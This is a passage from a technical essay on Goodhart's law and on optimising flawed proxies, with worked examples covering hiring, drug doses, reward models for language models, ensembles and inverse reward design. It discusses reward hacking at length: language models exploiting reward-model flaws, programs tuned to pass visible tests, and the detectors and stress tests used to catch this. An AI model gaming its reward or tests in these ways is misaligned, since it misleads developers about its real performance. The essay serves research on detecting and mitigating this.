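| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The gap between score and θ widens as the pool grows, but θ also rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal errors. With errors that average zero, it is

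expected θ = average θ + (score − average score) × share of the proxy's variance due to θ

This always increases with the score, so the top scorer is still the best choice, but the employer should expect less of her than her score suggests.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players by height alone, and describes this as the easiest version of the problem to handle because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The correction changes the decision only when some scores contain more error than others. For example, an applicant who scores 3 on B has an expected θ of 1.5, while one who scores 2.5 on the more accurate proxy A has an expected θ of 1.67. The employer should hire the second applicant despite her lower score.

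### When errors have heavy tails

The top scorer may be a poor choice if very large errors are too common. Suppose a marking fault adds points to the B score of one applicant in 1,000, regardless of her θ. Every fault adds at least 20 points, half add more than 40, and one in ten adds more than 200.

| Applicants | Chance that at least one score is faulty | Winner's average θ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
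| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.01 |

With 10,000 applicants, the biggest fault determines who wins. The winner's score is typically close to 300, but her expected θ is almost the same as a randomly chosen applicant's. The employer would have done better with 100 to 200 applicants. He might not notice the danger in advance, because a trial run with 200 applicants has an 82% chance of containing no faults.

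A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error is independent of θ and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected θ returns to its ordinary average as selection grows ever stronger. This happens because an enormous sum of θ and such an error is almost certainly due to the error. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and θ has no upper limit, stronger selection instead raises expected θ without limit.

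*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse outcome when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than θ's: the proxy and θ become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, with the marking faults, which follow a power law, an applicant who scores 5 has an expected θ of 2.5, while one who scores 50 has an expected θ close to 0.

An employer who knew about the faults could avoid them by ignoring every score above 10 and hiring the best of the rest. An analyst uses the same reasoning to discount a wild reading from an instrument that occasionally fails. The employer would need to know roughly where scores stop being believable, which is hard to learn from a sample with few extreme scores.

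### Extreme conditions, causal mistakes and gaming

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls the effect of selecting for error "regressional" and adds three other ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Several of the four often operate at once.

In the "extremal" kind, optimisation reaches conditions that nobody has observed. Suppose the benefit of a drug at dose x is 2x − 0.1x². In a trial with doses between 0 and 2, the squared term is so small that a straight line with a slope of 1.8 fits well. That line predicts a benefit of 36 at a dose of 20, but the true benefit there is zero, and the best dose is 10. Sometimes the process itself changes, as when an instrument starts to read too low in wind faster than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares this problem to extrapolating beyond one's data, and describes it as harder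 to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be sudden.

"Causal" failures arise when somebody acts on a proxy without understanding what connects it to the goal. Suppose pupils' marks on each of two tests are the sum of their knowledge, their exam technique and some luck, each with variance 1 and independent of the others. The marks on the two tests correlate at 0.67. If a teacher then drills everyone until they all have equally good technique, marks rise on both tests, but the correlation between them falls to 0.5. In a more extreme case, the teacher changes the marks themselves, which does nothing for learning. The surrogate paradox, in which a drug can improve a proxy while harming the patient by another route, is also a causal failure.

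The intervention may also change the conditions that made the proxy informative. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a company that uses a model of local wind speeds to choose sites for windmills. If it builds enough windmills in one area, they slow the wind.

The last kind, "adversarial", involves other people with goals of their own. Suppose a lender accepts any loan whose score on B is 2. The average quality of such loans is 1. If a broker can see their true quality and keeps the better half, the loans he passes on have an average quality of 0.44. He hasn't altered any scores, and the lender couldn't have predicted the drop from records made before the broker arrived.

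People can also respond by changing what they do. In a well-known story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect.

Each kind of failure needs a different check. More data from the usual range helps with ordinary selection error, but not much with failures at extreme values. An experiment can reveal a causal mistake, but people may behave differently in a small experiment than they will once the proxy affects their income.

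### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

Optimisation can be harmful even when the proxy has no measurement error and nobody cheats. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world whose value depends on several features that compete for limited resources. Each feature is good, and each has a lowest possible level. A person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the machine keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

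One of their examples is a company that recommends content online. It cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users have limited attention. The company's proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Diversity, like engagement, is costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

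Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none of the four can fall below 0. Value starts at 16. As the machine moves resources into revenue and engagement equally, value rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls, reaching 14.1 when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the others are at 0. The proxy rises the whole time, from 2 to 14.1.

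Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest level. If one of them were any higher, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and raise its score. The argument depends on features competing for resources, since reducing an omitted feature that uses none would not raise the score.

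Losing the omitted features is not always bad overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for a condition that guarantees harm. The condition is that, for any level of value, the states that are at least that good and within the available resources form a closed and bounded (compact) set, even when the features' lower limits are ignored. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any one direction either exceeds the resources or drops value below that level. They prove that when this condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value below any chosen level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough.

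### Neth's criticism and his alternative

Neth tests this condition on a world with two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit the possibilities to those where

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible state has x and y both at 3.32, for a value of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone, a machine that maximises it ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0. This lowers the value from 6 to 4.25 if the machine starts at x = 3 and y = 3, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at x = 2 and y = 2.

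Compactness holds in both cases, but the machine does harm in only one, so Neth considers the condition too weak. Compactness guarantees harm only if omitted features can fall far enough, and here y cannot fall below 0. If y could fall to −2, the machine would end with x at 4.30 and a value of 2.30, which is worse than either starting point.

The condition is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value that has a lower bound. Suppose value is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks the states exactly as x + y does but never falls below 0. The set of feasible states with value at least 0 then includes every feasible state, so it is unbounded and therefore not compact. But maximising x from (3, 3) still reduces value from 0.998 to 0.986.

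Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest possible value, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest level. If it holds, maximising the proxy can't produce the best outcome, which is true from both starting points. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature is now above its lowest level, and that every possible state in which that feature is at its lowest would be worse than the present. If it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are now. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because the best state without y, worth 4.25, is worse than the first but not the second.

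Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By the earlier theorem, optimisation will eliminate the omitted feature, and the condition is that eliminating it would be worse than the status quo. The condition is still useful because people can often judge whether it holds. Hospital managers may not know how much shorter waits would have to be to make up for less kindness, but they can be confident that patients would be worse off than they are now with no kindness, however short the wait. To judge this, they only need to rank the outcomes, not assign them numerical values.

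Neth also measures the loss from maximising the proxy instead of true value. In the example, this loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.39, so it would be worth sacrificing up to that much value to measure and maximise true value. Compared with doing nothing, maximising the proxy loses 1.75 when starting from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 when starting from (2, 2).

These results describe only where optimisation ends. If the machine starting from (2, 2) uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any y, value first rises to 6, at x = 4 and y = 2, and then falls, so stopping there would be far better than continuing. Neth recommends stopping when things start to get worse, then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether θ is rising or falling, though not by how much. Even the direction can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or have other causes.

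Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest regularly changing the proxy so that it always includes the features to which value is currently most and least sensitive, while the machine holds the others constant. In theory this leads to the best state. But as Neth points out, the method requires measuring how every feature affects value, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

### Training language models on a learned reward

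Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error, to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to represent is the true reward.

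A simpler method, best-of-n, does not train the language model further. It generates n answers to each question and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, just as the employer hires the top scorer.

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of what happens as a proxy is optimised in 2022, using models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model instead of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold reward.

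They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new system's answers differ from the original's. It is zero if both give every answer with the same probability. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold reward followed these curves:

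best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they run out. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at 0.80 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. With the best of 60,000, it falls to 0.53. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

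Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Selection error cannot explain the decline if the errors were normal and independent, because the true reward would then always rise with the proxy. Either the errors did not meet those conditions, or one of the other mechanisms contributed. The experiment also measured agreement with the gold model rather than with people, so any fault that the gold model shared with the smaller models would not have shown up in the results.

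### Where the turning point comes from

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain why the true reward under best-of-n often rises and then falls. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its percentile on the proxy, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless because they exploit a flaw in the reward model. The average quality of the chosen answer is then

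n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n + 1)

A single answer has an average quality of 0.49. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score raises the average to 0.81 when there are 10 answers, but lowers it to 0.36 when there are 100. Average quality is highest with 9 or 10 answers. With more, the chance of including a worthless one increases faster than the quality of the rest.

They state a theorem that, as n increases, the true reward keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the top one in a million answers in the example had a quality of 1. The average quality would rise, fall almost to zero by n = 1,000, and rise again to nearly 1 by n = 10 million. The claim holds for best-of-n if true quality rises and then falls just once as the proxy score increases.

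In that case, a developer can find the best n by having people grade a sample of answers and calculating which n gives the highest average grade. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, does this for best-of-n and for two gentler variants, one of which sometimes returns an answer other than the highest-scoring one. The sample has to include enough of the highest-scoring answers, because the harmful errors are concentrated among them.

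### Why staying close to the original model may not be enough

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalise the language model in proportion to its KL divergence from the initial model, to keep it near the behaviour on which the reward model was reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward reached at any given divergence, although they cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

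Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail completely when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer once in a million times, and an error gives that answer a proxy reward of a million. A new model that gives the answer once in a thousand times gets an average reward of about 1,000 from it, yet its KL divergence from the original is only 0.006. By comparison, generating two answers and choosing the better one has a divergence of 0.19. A model can therefore get a huge proxy reward while its answers are almost always the same as before, and no more useful.

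Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on 30,000 strings of random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score very highly. Producing the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These models therefore did not seem vulnerable to this failure, but other reward signals may have heavier tails. Light tails guarantee a good result only if the errors are independent of the true reward, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice.

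### Defining reward hacking by correlation

"Reward hacking" often means getting a high score in an unintended way, which leaves open how bad the result must be. *Correlated Proxies* (Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition based on a reference policy, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets.

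One of the paper's examples is a traffic controller. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. But it might fail if the controller can have a car drive slowly, drive briskly or block a slip road so that motorway traffic flows freely.

| Behaviour | How often the reference policy does it | Proxy reward (speed) | True reward (short journeys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive slowly | 50% | 0 | 0 |
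| Drive briskly | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Block the slip road | 0.1% | 3 | −5 |

The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.88 under the reference policy, because that policy almost never blocks the road. But a controller that maximises the proxy blocks the road all the time and gets a true reward of −5, compared with 0.49 for the reference policy. The correlation gives almost no information about behaviour that is rare under the policy used to measure it.

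Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise departures from familiar behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the objective as

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The χ² divergence compares how often the new and reference policies do each thing. To calculate it, one squares each new frequency, divides by the corresponding reference frequency, adds up the results and subtracts 1. The penalty is heavier for a less reliable proxy, which has a lower r.

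√χ² is 1.0 for always driving briskly and 31.6 for always blocking the road, because blocking the road was so rare. The penalty of 7.5 for always blocking the road far exceeds the proxy reward of 3. The KL divergence for the same behaviour is only 6.9, so it penalises rare behaviour much less. Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations a policy reaches as well as its individual actions, since many slightly unusual actions can add up to a very unusual situation.

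### Preparing for the worst possible true reward

Liu and colleagues go further by considering every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. For each policy they calculate its result under the worst of these rewards, then choose the policy whose worst result is best. If V is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, and the proxy is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 there, the new policy's improvement over the reference is at least

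V × [r × average proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (average proxy)²)]

The important change is to subtract the squared average proxy inside the last square root. This removes the penalty for departures exactly in proportion to the proxy and leaves a penalty only for the rest. The table applies both methods to the traffic example.

| Policy | Drives briskly | Blocks the slip road | Proxy reward | True reward |
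|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Maximise the proxy | 0% | 100% | 3.00 | −5.00 |
| Laidlaw's penalty | 98.9% | 1.1% | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Worst-case method | 99.4% | 0.6% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

Both methods nearly double the reference policy's true reward, although both still block the road more often than it did.

Liu and colleagues tested the worst-case method on simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a small tomato-watering game, as well as on a language model. The proxies were flawed in different ways. For example, the pandemic proxy left out political costs, and the glucose proxy used the patient's expected costs instead of a measure of health. They compared the worst-case method with Laidlaw's and ran every method with five random seeds.

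The new method had the best results under the worst-case reward, as expected, since it optimises for the worst case. Its true reward was competitive with that of Laidlaw's method. A more independent check used 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method generally had a higher average and varied less. A version that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features did even better at some correlations, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features absent from its training.

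Part of the improvement came from better estimation. Both methods train a separate network to estimate how unusual each behaviour is, and Laidlaw's original version did not train it for long. When Liu and colleagues trained this network longer, Laidlaw's method also did better in the worst case.

Finding r requires measuring the true reward, so Liu and colleagues instead chose the value that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. When a policy did something the reference policy had never done, the worst case was unlimited, so they left those runs out of the worst-case scores and separately reported how often they happened. Reward hacking is most likely when behaviour is unfamiliar, so the worst-case scores are incomplete without those frequencies.

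### Reward errors that do no harm

A proxy can also be wrong without doing damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods make answers with above-average rewards more likely. In a simplified model, the strength of the push towards an answer is

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

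Suppose a model gives an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20% of the time and bad ones (−1) the rest of the time. The average reward is −0.62. The push towards the excellent answer is 0.01 × 1.62 ≈ 0.016, and the push towards the mediocre one is 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as strong, so training moves the model towards the mediocre answer. Once the model gives that answer almost every time, the average reward is about 0.8, and the push towards the rare excellent answer is tiny.

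Now suppose the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. Only the excellent answer then has an above-average reward, so training moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that an error like this can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

Other errors make little difference. An answer with a below-average reward generally loses probability, so it hardly matters how low the reward is, unless the answer was really the best one. Errors on very unlikely answers also matter little, because training changes an answer's probability in proportion to how likely it already is. Rare answers with enormous rewards can still be dangerous, but Shang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training lasts a limited time. The longer training lasts, the rarer an answer must be for their guarantee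 to hold.

These results affect how developers should judge reward models. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the right answer higher. Shang and colleagues proposed a version that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores every rejected answer below the language model's average, since training is unlikely to favour those answers. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 and some were negative, so developers still can't rely on either measure to choose a reward model.

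They also tested partial credit by training a small language model to follow two instructions at once. One scheme gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. If one instruction was initially much easier for the model, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but could learn both under the stricter scheme. If the two were similarly easy, both schemes tended to work. In some further experiments with instructions of unequal difficulty, partial credit succeeded and the stricter scheme failed, so a developer should try both schemes.

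### Testing for gaming

If a system's score rises during training, the developer needs to find out whether the system has improved or learned to exploit the scoring. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built six automatic detectors that look for signs such as unusual sequences of actions, sudden jumps in reward and interference with the reward calculation. On 2,156 runs labelled by experts, the detectors caught 81.7% of the runs that involved hacking, and 78.4% of the runs they flagged were real cases.

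Those figures could be much worse where hacking is rare. If a fifth of the labelled runs involved hacking, the detectors wrongly flagged about 5.6% of the honest runs. With the same error rates and hacking in 1% of runs, only 13% of flagged runs would involve hacking. Two of the six detectors also compare the proxy reward with the true reward, so they work only where somebody can measure both.

In a stress test, developers deliberately make gaming possible to see whether it happens. Suppose a developer trains a system to write programs that pass automatic tests. She prepares two versions of each task, one in which the system can see the tests and one in which it can't, and runs the system on each version before and after training.

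| | Tests visible | Tests hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 48% |
| After training | 90% | 60% |

The visible score rose by 40 points, but the hidden score rose by only 12. The 28-point difference strongly suggests that the system learned to write programs specifically for the visible tests. If the hidden tests are harder or cover different requirements, the difference could have another cause.

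She can also test the proxy by selecting more and more strongly on it. She picks the program with the highest proxy score from each batch, using batches of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 programs, and has experts grade 100 winners at each batch size. If the experts' grades stop rising while the proxy score keeps rising, she has found roughly where to stop. This tests only selection among programs the current system writes, so she should repeat it as training changes the system.

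Both tests will miss loopholes that don't occur during testing. The developer should therefore also have people read some of the highest-scoring outputs from ordinary use. A random sample of all outputs would be less useful for finding loopholes, because selecting for high scores also selects for outputs that the proxy overrates.

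## Optimising several proxies at once

A developer who doesn't trust any single proxy can optimise several together, hoping that an answer which exploits a flaw in one will score badly on the others. This works only if the others don't have the same flaw. Suppose three graders score three answers out of 10.

| Answer | Graders' scores | True value |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 6, 6 | 6 |
| Q | 10, 10, 1 | 3 |
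| R | 9, 9, 9 | 2 |

If only P and Q are available, the mean favours Q (7 against 6), while the minimum favours P (6 against 1). The minimum gives the better result because one grader noticed what was wrong with Q. Once R is available, both rules choose it, although it is the worst of the three. All the graders overrate R by 7 points, and no one could detect this from their scores alone.

### Rules for combining scores

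The table applies the common rules to the same scores.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice between P and Q | Choice among all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 7 | 9 | Q | R |
| Median | 6 | 10 | 9 | Q | Q |
| Minimum | 6 | 1 | 9 | P | R |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 6 | 2.8 | 9 | P | R |
| Mean, with each score capped at 6 | 6 | 4.3 | 6 | P | P or R |

Every method except the median and the cap selects R outright. The median selects Q, because it ignores the score from the one grader who was right about Q. Under the cap, P and R tie for first.

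The mean is best when the graders' errors are independent and roughly normal. If five graders each have an error variance of 1, their mean has an error variance of 0.2 and their minimum has an error variance of 0.45, so the minimum ranks answers less accurately. The minimum is also too low by 1.16 on average, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The minimum is still worth using if graders occasionally overrate an answer by a wide margin, since one sound grader can then block that answer. But it also lets one grader block a good answer by mistake.

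A penalty for disagreement is a compromise between the two:

score = mean − penalty weight × variance of the graders' scores

Q's scores have a variance of 18, so a penalty weight of 0.5 lowers its score from 7 to −2. But the same penalty gives an answer with scores of 6, 6 and 10 a final score of 5.6, less than P's 6, even though no grader scored it lower than P.

A developer can also train several reward models from the same starting model and average their parameters to make a single model. If each score is a weighted sum of features, the new model's score is exactly the mean of the original models' scores, but for neural networks this is only approximately true. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which averaging made reward models more reliable on unfamiliar text. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, but it gives only one score, so the developer can't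 see where the original models disagree.

With a cap or threshold, scoring above a certain level brings no extra benefit. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants with occasional marking faults, the top scorer had an expected θ of about 0.01. If the employer instead chooses at random among everyone who scored above 3, about 180 applicants qualify, roughly 10 of them because of a fault, and the one he hires has an expected θ of 1.66. However, he also ignores real differences among the best applicants. If there were no faults, the top scorer would have an expected θ of 2.7.

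*JudgePanel* (2026) describes a softer version for training a language model on several rewards. Each reward has a target score, and the reward's weight rises quickly while the average score is below the target and falls slowly once it is above. This is meant to shift training towards the harder rewards rather than to prevent gaming, but it also reduces the benefit of pushing any one score higher and higher.

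### The first tests of reward-model ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models whose outputs are combined. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models, using Gao and colleagues' method of letting a much larger "gold" model stand in for people. The five models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Because human raters often disagree, Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed.

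"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" first used each ensemble of reward models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers. The final gold reward, which is the score from a separate model standing in for human preferences, was about 30% higher than single reward models achieved on average, and about 75% higher when some of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, optimising the ensemble's mean score eventually lowered the gold reward, but optimising the minimum score or penalising variance among the scores did not.

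The decline in gold reward was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance reduced the decline, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Preventing it with a single reward model required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles of four did better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model made little difference.

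These results made ensembles look like a nearly complete solution, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained model with ensembles whose members came from different ones. Two of the tasks used real human preferences.

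Reward models with similar accuracy can still favour different outputs when used for optimisation. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest reward models predicted human preferences with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

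The next table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model, according to a larger reward model.

| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining | 90% |

Ensembles worked better when their members were more independent. The rule for combining scores mattered less, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. This differs from Coste and colleagues' result with the wrong labels, perhaps because Eisenstein and colleagues chose among at most 64 answers, so there were fewer chances for a large error to decide which answer was chosen.

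Eisenstein and colleagues also had to solve a problem with using the minimum or median of several reward models' scores. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so both scores can be shifted by any constant. If one model scores every answer 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum will always be that model's score. To address this, they added a small training penalty that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

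### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits in models trained by reinforcement learning against the ensembles, and traced them to errors that all the members shared. About half of the answers from a model trained to be a helpful assistant contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more of the original text. A model trained to write factually accurate summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, which lowers the risk of factual errors.

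A penalty for disagreement often can't stop an optimiser from exploiting an error that all the proxies share. Suppose people slightly prefer longer summaries, and five reward models learn to give 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra 100 characters. They will apply the same rates to lengths that weren't in their training data. Taking the minimum of the five scores still gives 0.8 points per 100 characters, and taking the mean minus the standard deviation gives 0.86, so longer summaries always score higher. Subtracting 0.5 times the variance from the mean does eventually lower the score, but only after 5,000 extra characters.

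Eisenstein and colleagues graded the results with a larger reward model, trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, and with a separate language model, PaLM 2, which was not trained on them. PaLM 2's grades revealed more reward hacking, so anyone who had relied on the larger reward model alone would have thought the ensembles safer than they were.

Running five large reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by giving the models one shared network with a separate final layer each, then takes the minimum of their scores. But models that share most of their network will probably share more of their errors. *UMM-RM* cites a comparison in which models with small adjustments throughout the network protected better against reward hacking than models that differed only in the last layer.

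### What later work adds

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces a reward when an ensemble's estimates disagree or when human raters give inconsistent scores. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than with other methods, but the tests used simple grid worlds, simulated robots and simulated raters. The method also assumes that large errors come with large disagreement. This is false for answer R, where the graders' error is 7 and their disagreement is zero.

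Many developers now reward language models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model marks one by one. Each criterion serves as a proxy, but if one judge marks ten of them and overrates confident writing, all ten scores can be too high. Using several judges helps less than it might seem, since language models often make the same mistakes. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list rubric grading among the settings in which a model may learn to exploit its judge. They also suggest that when developers keep retraining a judge and a model against each other, the two may develop the same blind spots. This is part of a hypothesis meant to unify earlier findings, but they do not test it with an experiment of their own.

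Automatic checkers and judges make different mistakes. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem can't distinguish a valid proof from a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A judge who reads the reasoning may notice that it was invented but miss an arithmetic error, so a checker and a judge together are more useful than two judges.

Giving a component more weight in a combined reward may not raise its score. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training language models to write formal descriptions of processes. One reward gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax, but a Llama model trained with it had a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a different reward. Training had settled on a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the syntax rules. A Qwen model responded somewhat better to the weights.

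Correlations between rewards complicate this further. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts for them much as the best weights for correlated measurements do. Both approaches sometimes produce negative weights. With four rewards, 87.1% of answers under this method had a valid format and scored above zero, compared with 83.3% under an existing method.

One possible reason is that the existing method rescales each reward within a small group of answers. If four answers have length scores between 0.61 and 0.76, rescaling the scores to a variance of 1 makes these trivial differences count heavily. But the developers had given accuracy twice the weight of the next reward, and adjusting for correlation raised this to 2.8 times. That may be sensible if the rewards are reflective proxies for one kind of quality, but a correlation between separate goals is no reason to change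 how much each one matters.

### Treating a stated objective as evidence

The rules so far treat a proxy's score as something to maximise. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the proxy reward as evidence about what its designer wanted. A designer usually tries a reward in some training situations and adjusts it until the system behaves well there. The reward she settles on therefore says a lot about her wishes in those situations but little about her wishes elsewhere. They write this as

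P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a designer trains a robot on maps of grass and dirt and rewards it for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered. The fact that her reward doesn't mention lava is not evidence that lava is safe, because there was no lava in training and she could have written the same reward even if she had wanted the robot to avoid it.

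Suppose the robot can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing lava or in 8 by going around, and it loses 1 point per step. A robot that takes the stated reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that sees even a 5% chance that crossing lava loses 100 points expects to lose 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 9 points on the short route and 8 on the long one, so it goes around. In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule, under which the robot planned for the worst of a sample of possible rewards. It entered lava less often than the literal robot.

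In another test, the robot had two sensors whose terrain readings always matched during training. The designer's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have produced the same behaviour. In the new environment, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to a place that both sensors identified as the target, which worked only because their readings of lava differed.

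Caution makes the robot avoid good unfamiliar things, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The method also requires the true reward to be among the possibilities the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several proxies. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the robot combines them as independent evidence about one true reward, so she doesn't have to find a single formula that works in every environment. But if she forgets the same thing in every environment, the rewards will all share that error.

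Two rewards may also conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The options are $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The reward based on her statement therefore gives time nine times the weight of money, and the reward based on her purchases does the reverse. Averaging the weights values an hour at $1 and selects the $2 flight, which neither source supports.

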